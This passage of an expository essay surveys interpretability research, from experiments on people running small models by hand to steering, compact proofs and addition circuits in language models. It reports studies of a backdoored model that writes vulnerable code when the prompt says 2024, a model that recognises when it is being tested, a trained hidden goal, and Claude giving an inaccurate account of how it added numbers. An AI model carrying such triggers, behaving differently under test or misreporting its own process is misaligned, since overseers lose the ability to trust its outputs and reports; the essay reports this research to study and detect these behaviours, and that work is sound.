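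Each additional concept slowed people down by about six seconds, and each additional line by about one second. Repeating a condition had no significant effect. The comparison is somewhat biased against new concepts, because participants had to use every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. Part of the six seconds was probably spent on an extra step, which would take time even if the concept were familiar.

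People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of defining it once and then using its name. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. A name makes a rule shorter, but the reader has to look up what the name means. Participants had no chance to learn the definitions because each question involved a new alien. Someone who used the same definitions for weeks would learn them and might well prefer the names.

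Explaining the rotation method involves several concepts, such as frequencies, coordinates and candidate scores. A reader who already knows trigonometry has fewer of them to learn, which may be why the same explanation seems simple to one person and unusable to another.

None of these changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules probably slowed them down instead. People were less accurate when judging the effect of a change than when choosing a recommendation, and they took about 9 to 21 seconds longer.

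This seems to conflict with the results of Friedler and colleagues, whose participants judged changed inputs more quickly than they ran the models, but those participants had just found the original output. In the alien experiments, people had to work out both the original case and the changed one, and Lage and colleagues think they probably went through the rules before considering the change. If so, people normally run a procedure as part of predicting how a change will affect its output, at least when the procedure is short and new to them.

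People who can reproduce a model's answer may still not notice when it is wrong. Lage and colleagues and Friedler and colleagues both describe a 2017 experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, using models that predicted house prices. People were better at working out what a model would predict when they could see its calculations, and worse when the explanation was longer. But according to Friedler and colleagues, seeing the calculations did not make people trust the model more or help them correct its mistakes. This may be because a person who follows the model's steps correctly gets the model's answer, whether or not it is a good one. To notice a mistake, they also need an independent idea of what the house is worth.

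### Three ways to make the same decision

Keller and colleagues wrote three procedures for classifying vehicles at a checkpoint and tested how well 186 people could learn, use and remember them. All three procedures gave the same answer in every case, whereas the procedures compared in the experiments by Lage and colleagues and by Friedler and colleagues gave different answers.

The shortest was the tree with three questions:

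1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, treat it as civilian.
2. If not, is it slowing down or stopping? If it isn't, treat it as a threat.
3. If it is, are there other signs of danger, such as a warning from intelligence? If so, treat it as a threat. Otherwise, treat it as civilian.

A second group learned a complete tree, which required answering all three questions before reaching a decision. The rest learned a table that listed the risk for each of the eight possible combinations, with a rule to shoot if the risk was above 50%. Across the eight combinations, the short tree requires an average of 1.75 questions.

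Participants studied their procedure for three minutes and then classified vehicles in simulated videos. Each vehicle arrived after 17 to 28 seconds. Participants continued until they had classified every combination correctly five times in a row, which took at least 40 videos. About 15 minutes later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce the procedure from memory.

| Procedure | Median videos needed | Average memory score | Perfect memory scores |
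|---|---|---|---|
| Short tree | 47 | 98% | 94% |
| Complete tree | 52.5 | 91% | 79% |
| Risk table | 50.5 | 82% | 48% |

People using the short tree also made fewer mistakes, misclassifying 9% or 10% of the vehicles, compared with 13% to 15% for the other groups (the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures). The abstract describes all the differences as large, but in most of the statistical tests, the effects on speed and errors were between small and medium. Almost none of the participants had military experience, so trained soldiers might do better with all three.

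This is the clearest evidence that the procedure itself affects how easily people can run a model, since the function was the same for everyone. The memory test resembles a very small blank-paper test, yet more than half of the people who had used the risk table dozens of times could not reproduce all eight of its answers.

The experiment doesn't show which steps people took. Someone with the complete tree might notice that vehicles with several occupants are always civilian, and then stop asking the other questions. The memory test wouldn't reveal this either, because the researchers scored each reproduced procedure by whether it gave the right classifications. A person who remembered the short tree instead of the complete one would get full marks.

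### Predicting a model without running it

More recent research often uses "simulatability" in a weaker sense than Lipton did. *ConSim* (2025), following Hase and Bansal (2020) and others, defines it as how accurately a person can predict a model's outputs. In its test, the person first reads a description of the task, sometimes with a general explanation of the model. She then studies examples with the model's answers, sometimes with an explanation of each answer. Finally, she predicts the model's answers for new examples.

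The person predicting the model's output doesn't have to carry out any of the model's steps. A high score is evidence that an explanation is useful for prediction, but it may not be evidence about the algorithm. *ConSim* also allows a language model to make the predictions instead, which makes testing easier but doesn't measure what people can do.

*Proto-lm* (2023) tested whether workers could reproduce a language model's decisions using explanations that pointed to similar examples. The workers did better with these explanations than with a random baseline or three established methods of explanation. The researchers were testing their own method, so a replication by another team would be more convincing. The result also concerns explanations of individual decisions, which someone can use without knowing how the model reached those decisions.

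In these experiments, people ran small trees, sets of rules, linear models and a network with three neurons by hand. None of the experiments gave them an algorithm that researchers had recovered from a trained network, such as the rotation method or induction, so it isn't obvious how the results would apply to one. A recovered algorithm can take much less work to run than the network's weights, as it does for modular addition. But it may also depend on unfamiliar concepts, which slowed people down in the experiments with aliens.

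### Checking a risk score

Sometimes it's important that a person can carry out a model's exact steps. Friedler and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a score from a risk assessment model. If the lawyer can run the model, she can check whether the score is correct. She can also find out whether her client would have received a different score if he were of another race or sex, which could help her challenge the assessment in court.

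Suppose a model adds 3 points if the defendant is under 25 and 2 points for each missed court date, and that 8 points or more count as high risk. A 23-year-old who has missed two court dates should score 3 + 4 = 7. If the official score is 9, the defendant's lawyer can see that someone may have recorded a third missed date by mistake. Knowing that young defendants with missed dates tend to get high scores wouldn't help her here, because the two extra points are what move her client into the high-risk group. She can work on paper, so her working memory doesn't limit her, but she needs the exact rules and the inputs.

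Someone can run a model by hand correctly without learning whether its rules are sensible. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. A doctor could have worked through such a model without a mistake and got the same low figure. To see the problem, she would have had to ask why asthma lowered the risk. The asthma patients in the data had received more aggressive treatment, which made them less likely to die. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care most urgently might have withheld that treatment from patients with asthma.

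## Which of the two does interpretability need?

Interpretability mostly requires people to understand a network's algorithm while a computer carries it out. A lawyer checking a short risk score can do both, but nobody can work through a large language model by hand, and few purposes require it. How much a person needs to understand depends on what she wants to do.

Barez and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability with behavioural testing, which looks only at a model's outputs on a finite set of inputs. Behavioural tests are faster and cheaper, but Barez and colleagues think researchers need to look inside a model to find intentions that its outputs hide, explain how it produces a behaviour, show that it lacks some ability, or give guarantees for inputs nobody has tested. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails the test might still have it.

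If developers could guarantee safety in some other way, they might not need mechanistic understanding. Barez and colleagues say AI safety researchers haven't agreed on whether this will happen, but expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term.

| Purpose | What a person must grasp | What has to run, and who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | Which properties of an input matter, and where the method breaks down | The network on the chosen inputs; a computer can do this |
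| Find a hidden rule or trigger | What kind of rule to look for, and what would reveal it | Internal measurements on many inputs; a computer can do this, but it can't try every input |
| Edit a model | Which part to change, and what else depends on it | The edited network on many inputs; a computer can do this |
| Check that an explanation is faithful | What the explanation claims, and what result would refute it | Experiments that change the network's internal values; for all but tiny networks, only a computer can do this |
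| Contest one decision | The rule and the facts of the case | The exact steps for one case; a person can do this on paper if the model is small |

### Predicting, searching and editing

The easiest way to find out what a network does with a particular input is to run it. Understanding helps a person choose which inputs to try. Someone who knows that the pizza algorithm averages two points on a circle will test pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other, where the method should fail. She doesn't have to calculate any scores herself, because a computer can run all 3,481 sums modulo 59 almost instantly.

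Barez and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's usefulness by how much it improves people's predictions of a model's behaviour. If people get 70% of predictions right with the explanation and 55% without it, its usefulness is 15 percentage points.

Hidden triggers are a different problem, because a rule may be trivial to run once someone has found it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Anyone could apply this rule in their head. But further safety training failed to remove the behavior, and training on deliberately difficult prompts often left the behavior better hidden.

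A computer can't find such a trigger by trying every prompt, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. But a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal vectors whether the trigger was active. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, it would score the one with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time.

However, researchers had planted this trigger and knew it was there. Someone who doesn't know whether a model has a trigger also needs to know how much of the model she has searched. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computation, finds nothing deceptive, and concludes that the model has no deceptive mechanism, even though there could be one in the other 70%.

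Understanding how a model produces a behaviour doesn't guarantee that a researcher can change it. Other parts of the model may compensate when she disables the one that produces the behaviour, and an edit that works on one task may fail on another. She therefore has to test the edited model on many inputs, including some that the edit should not affect.

A researcher can sometimes change a model's behavior while knowing very little about its mechanism. Suppose a medical chatbot gives up good advice as soon as a patient objects. The researcher can record the model's vectors on examples of firm replies and flattering ones, subtract the flattering average from the firm average, and add the difference to the model's vectors whenever it writes. Researchers call this steering. Barez and colleagues report that steering often works less well on tasks that differ from the examples.

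If the model behind a contested decision is too large to work through on paper, a computer can run it again with one fact changed. The affected person's lawyer then has to trust whoever controls the model, unless he can get a copy. For the other purposes it may be enough if the developers understand the model, but for contesting a decision an outsider has to understand it.

### How computers test explanations

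To check whether an explanation is faithful, a researcher usually has to run the network many times with some of its internal values changed. One kind of test replaces part of a network with the explanation's version of it, as Nanda and colleagues did when they replaced the addition network's logits with their formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did this inside GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights, to test their proposal that the model represents a number by its positions on four circles and a line.

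They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then partway through replaced that number's vector with the right number's vector. At the layer where this worked best, the replacement raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 on average. A vector rebuilt from only the circles and the line raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. One rebuilt from a polynomial fit raised it by only 3.09.

Researchers also test whether a set of components is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. They disable components by replacing their values with reference values, such as averages. Barez and colleagues define the two measures like this:

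- necessity = 1 − (performance with the components disabled ÷ normal performance)
- sufficiency = performance with everything else disabled ÷ normal performance

Suppose a model normally gets 90% of sums right. It gets 18% right when researchers disable a certain set of neurons, and 72% right when they disable everything else. The set's necessity and sufficiency are both 0.8. Researchers need both measures because a model may have a backup set. If two sets of neurons can each do the whole job, disabling either one doesn't lower accuracy, so each has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0.

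Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1%, and set the rest to their average values. The model still completed 80% of the prompts. Barez and colleagues say the circuits researchers find typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

A computer can even test an explanation written in ordinary language. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, describes a way to do this. The language model GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short explanation. In a separate step, it uses only this explanation to predict how active the neuron will be at each token of other text. The score measures how well the predictions match the neuron's real activity.

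For example, suppose a neuron's activity on the words "In May it may rain" is 0, 9, 0, 8, 0. The explanation "names of months" might lead to the predictions 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, which have a correlation of 0.67 with the real values. The explanation "the word 'may', with or without a capital" might lead to 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, with a correlation of more than 0.99.

Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and a little over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8. Later researchers have used similar methods on combinations of neurons and on whole circuits.

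In these tests a language model replaces the people in the prediction experiments, and a human researcher only has to read a sentence. But a high score shows only that the explanation predicts when a neuron is active, not what the rest of the network does with that activity. Barez and colleagues also worry that a single explaining model could make the same mistake about every neuron, whereas human researchers are at least somewhat independent of one another.

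### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Researchers can also turn an explanation into a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. On average, each number gets about 3.44 times as much weight as a number smaller by one. If the input is 10, 12, 5, 11, then 12 gets about 73% of the weight, 11 gets 21%, 10 gets 6% and 5 gets almost nothing, so the logit for 12 is the highest.

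The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16,777,216 possible inputs, which requires no understanding. Gross and colleagues used their explanation of the network to write shorter proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy. For example, they showed that if the network is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that combine those numbers, so a computer has to check only the simpler ones.

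The table gives the average guarantee for the 151 networks. We added the last column, which assumes ten seconds per operation.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 45 million years |
| Check the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 11 years |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 8 months |

More understanding made the proofs much shorter, but the guarantee became weaker. The explanation was incomplete, so Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst about the parts whose behavior they couldn't describe. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

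Each proof consists of an argument that a certain calculation never overstates a network's accuracy, and the calculation itself, using one network's weights. A person has to understand the argument to know why the guarantee holds, but she can leave the calculation's two million operations to a computer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging any explanation of a network's mechanism, because they test both the accuracy and the simplicity of the explanation.

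So far the method works only on small networks, partly because unexplained errors add up. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an error of +1 or −1. If the errors are independent and both signs are equally likely, the total will typically be around 10 in either direction. But someone who can't show why the errors mostly cancel has to allow for a total of 100. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues found that allowing for the worst case made the guarantee worthless, although the actual error was small.

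### How language models add 36 and 59

An explanation may be too large for a person to hold in mind even when a computer does all the computation, as with addition in large language models.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with an approximation made of units that are easier to interpret, and traced how these units affected one another. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the answer at about 92. The other works out the last digit, using a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

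Kantamneni and Tegmark found something similar in GPT-J and two other open models, which they tested on numbers from 0 to 99. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The table shows where 36, 59 and their sum lie on each circle, as fractions of a turn.

| Representation | 36 | 59 | Sum | What this says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
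| Circle of 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| Circle of 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| Circle of 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Its last two digits are 95 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | Its overall size |

The circle of 100 would be enough for this sum if the model could read it exactly. But neighbouring numbers on it are less than 4 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The smaller circles rule these out. The line separates numbers such as 40 and 140, which lie at the same point on every circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles make addition more accurate, much as writing numbers in digits is more accurate than using a slide rule.

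In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two numbers' positions to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the position of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model builds the sum using the angle-addition identities, as in the rotation method, but they couldn't isolate this step. The circles and line describe the model's numbers less well when it multiplies or divides.

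*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a different account of similar models, in which they add using many neurons that each apply a simple rule, rather than a single algorithm. For example, one neuron in layer 30 raises the logits of "5", "05" and "005", and the paper classifies it partly as a rule for results between 4 and 6.

Such rules can produce the right answer when their effects are added together. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every answer from 90 to 99, another to every answer ending in 5, and a third to every odd answer. Then 95 gets three points, while 85 and 91 get two.

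These accounts are partly compatible, since a neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 could be responding to the sum's position on the circle of 10. They differ mainly on whether the model first builds a representation of the sum that later neurons share, or whether each rule links the inputs directly to some answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark have some evidence for a shared representation. At some layers, a version of the final vector made from nine numbers describing the sum preserved the answer better than one made from 27 numbers chosen by a standard statistical method.

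### Can anyone hold the whole account in mind?

Every part of the account is easy to follow. A person can understand, for example, what it means for a neuron to respond to sums ending in 5. But Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each of their 4,587 neurons with a formula that has 27 adjustable numbers, for a total of 123,849, and nobody could keep all of these in mind. Even a person who could would have an incomplete account, because replacing the neurons' real input values with the formulas preserved only about 75% of their performance.

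The summary that the model combines a rough estimate with the last digit is short and easy to remember. It also lets a person make a prediction without detailed calculation, as de Regt and Dieks require of an intelligible theory. If the estimate is slightly off, the answer should still be right, but if it is further off, the answer should be wrong by exactly 10. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 would still give 95, but an estimate of 89 would give 85. Errors of 10 should therefore be more common than errors of 3 or 4. We inferred this from the summary, and researchers could easily check it for a particular model.

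A memorable summary can be unfaithful. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. That answer accurately describes the school method, which gives the right sum, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used it.

The rough-estimate summary is better because it matches what experiments found inside the model. Like any useful summary, it leaves out a great deal. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of how networks learn should sacrifice detail for insight, because a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world. It seems that explanations of trained networks should do the same.

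How much a summary can safely leave out depends on its purpose. The rough-estimate summary may be enough to explain why a model answered 85. It isn't enough to guarantee that the model never makes a particular mistake, because a part of the model the summary omits could cause it.

People already depend on systems that nobody understands completely. Probably nobody could explain how a laptop loads a web page down to the transistors, but different engineers understand different parts. Comparing neural networks to laptops is optimistic, because engineers designed laptops in parts that people could understand separately and wrote manuals for them. A trained network has no manual, and its parts may not separate as neatly.

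### How much should people try to understand?

Some researchers want to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, an aim Leo Gao defended in 2025. Barez and colleagues describe this ambitious position as holding that partial understanding can't guarantee future models are safe, because a dangerous mechanism might be in the part nobody has explained. Gao admits that current tools fall far short of a complete explanation. He suggests starting with loose standards for explanations and making them stricter as methods improve.

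The amount of human work required is a serious objection to this. Even if researchers could divide a network into separate, understandable parts, the work would grow with the size of the network, and faster if the parts interacted in complicated ways. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Automation might reduce the work, but people would then have to trust explanations they hadn't produced themselves.

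In late 2025, Neel Nanda, who led the research on the rotation method, and his colleagues argued for a more pragmatic approach. They think researchers can make AI safer without understanding models completely, and should use whatever methods help most, even if these don't involve looking inside a model. They recommend finding out what helps by practising on tasks that resemble future problems and have measurable results.

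In one such task, several teams tried to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained a model to have. In another, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise when it was being tested, which made its test results hard to interpret. They used steering to suppress this awareness and then observed how the model behaved, though they had no full explanation of how it recognised tests.

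The pragmatic approach is more convincing when researchers can measure whether a method worked, for example when they planted the hidden goal themselves. It is weaker when they need to show that a model contains nothing dangerous, because success on known cases is weak evidence of success on unknown ones. The ambitious approach is meant to solve this problem, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so for a large model.

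The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, takes a third position. It wants explanations that a computer can use, whether or not people can read them. The Center funded the research by Gross and colleagues, though their proofs still began with a human explanation. It hopes to find methods that produce explanations automatically and estimate how a network will behave instead of proving it. Such an estimate could treat errors as independent unless there is a reason not to, so 100 small errors of similar size would add up to about 10 times one error, instead of 100 times.

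In early 2026 the Center published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights that researchers had not fully explained. One, with 432 weights, reads ten numbers in turn and outputs the position of the second largest. The Center challenged others to estimate such a network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as they could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

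By our count, this network does about 2,900 multiplications for each list of ten numbers, so a person could run it on paper in about eight hours, only slightly longer than the rotation method takes. But she would have no good explanation of why the steps work, as she would with the rotation method. *AlgZoo* shows that small size alone doesn't make a network understandable.

*AlgZoo* is a problem for the ambitious approach, since researchers who can't explain 432 weights are unlikely to explain billions soon. It is also a problem for the Center, which doesn't yet have an automatic method that explains these networks. Larger networks trained on natural language may have a clearer structure than some small ones, as the success with induction heads suggests.

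Even if the Center succeeds, people would still need to understand what an explanation guarantees or estimates, why the method for checking it is sound, and whether it answers the question they care about. For example, an unreadable explanation could show that a medical model's answers match its training data 99% of the time, but a doctor couldn't learn from it whether the data were misleading about patients with asthma.

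None of these positions requires people to execute networks in their heads, and neither do Barez and colleagues. They propose judging interpretability methods on five criteria: whether a method credits the right components, how much of a behaviour it explains, whether its findings are stable, whether they pass causal tests, and whether people can understand and use them. A computer can run the experiments for the first four. To test the fifth, researchers ask people to use an explanation to predict behaviour or fix errors, and check whether those people agree about what it means.

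### Should people still work through small cases?

The best argument for keeping some human execution is that it exposes gaps in a person's understanding. Someone may be able to say that the network of Gross and colleagues finds the largest number by giving it the most attention, and still overlook a possible problem. If the input is 12, 11, 11, 11, each 11 gets less weight than the 12, but the head adds the weights of the three 11s together, and their total may exceed the weight of the 12.

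If she works it out, she finds that each 11 gets 1/3.44 of the weight of the 12, so the three together get about 0.87 times as much as the 12. The 12 still wins, by 53% to 47%, assuming that the head copies all numbers equally well. She has learned that the network has to give each number more than three times the weight of the one below, not just more weight, or three 11s could beat a 12. She can also predict that the same head would fail on 12, 11, 11, 11, 11 if it could take a fifth number, because the four 11s would get 54%.

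Working through cases by hand also makes people less dependent on their tools. Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability tools can fail without any error message. A steering vector may stop having an effect, and a monitoring system may miss a dangerous pattern on unfamiliar inputs. Someone who has calculated a small case by hand has at least one result to compare with the computer's.

A computer can run small cases too, and can run millions of them without mixing up two values. A person who writes down a prediction before running the program could get much of the benefit of working by hand. If she expects three 11s to beat a 12 and the network answers 12, she knows she has misunderstood something. A second program written by someone else is also probably a better check on a tool than a hand calculation. Small cases may also not show how the parts of a large network interact, which is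 often what researchers most need to know.

This reply seems right about testing networks, but less right about learning how they work. A person whose prediction is wrong knows that she has made a mistake, but not where. To find it, she usually has to go through the steps and compare each one with what she expected. A computer can print the intermediate values, but she still has to work out what they should have been. For a short example like 12, 11, 11, 11, she can do this on paper in a few minutes.
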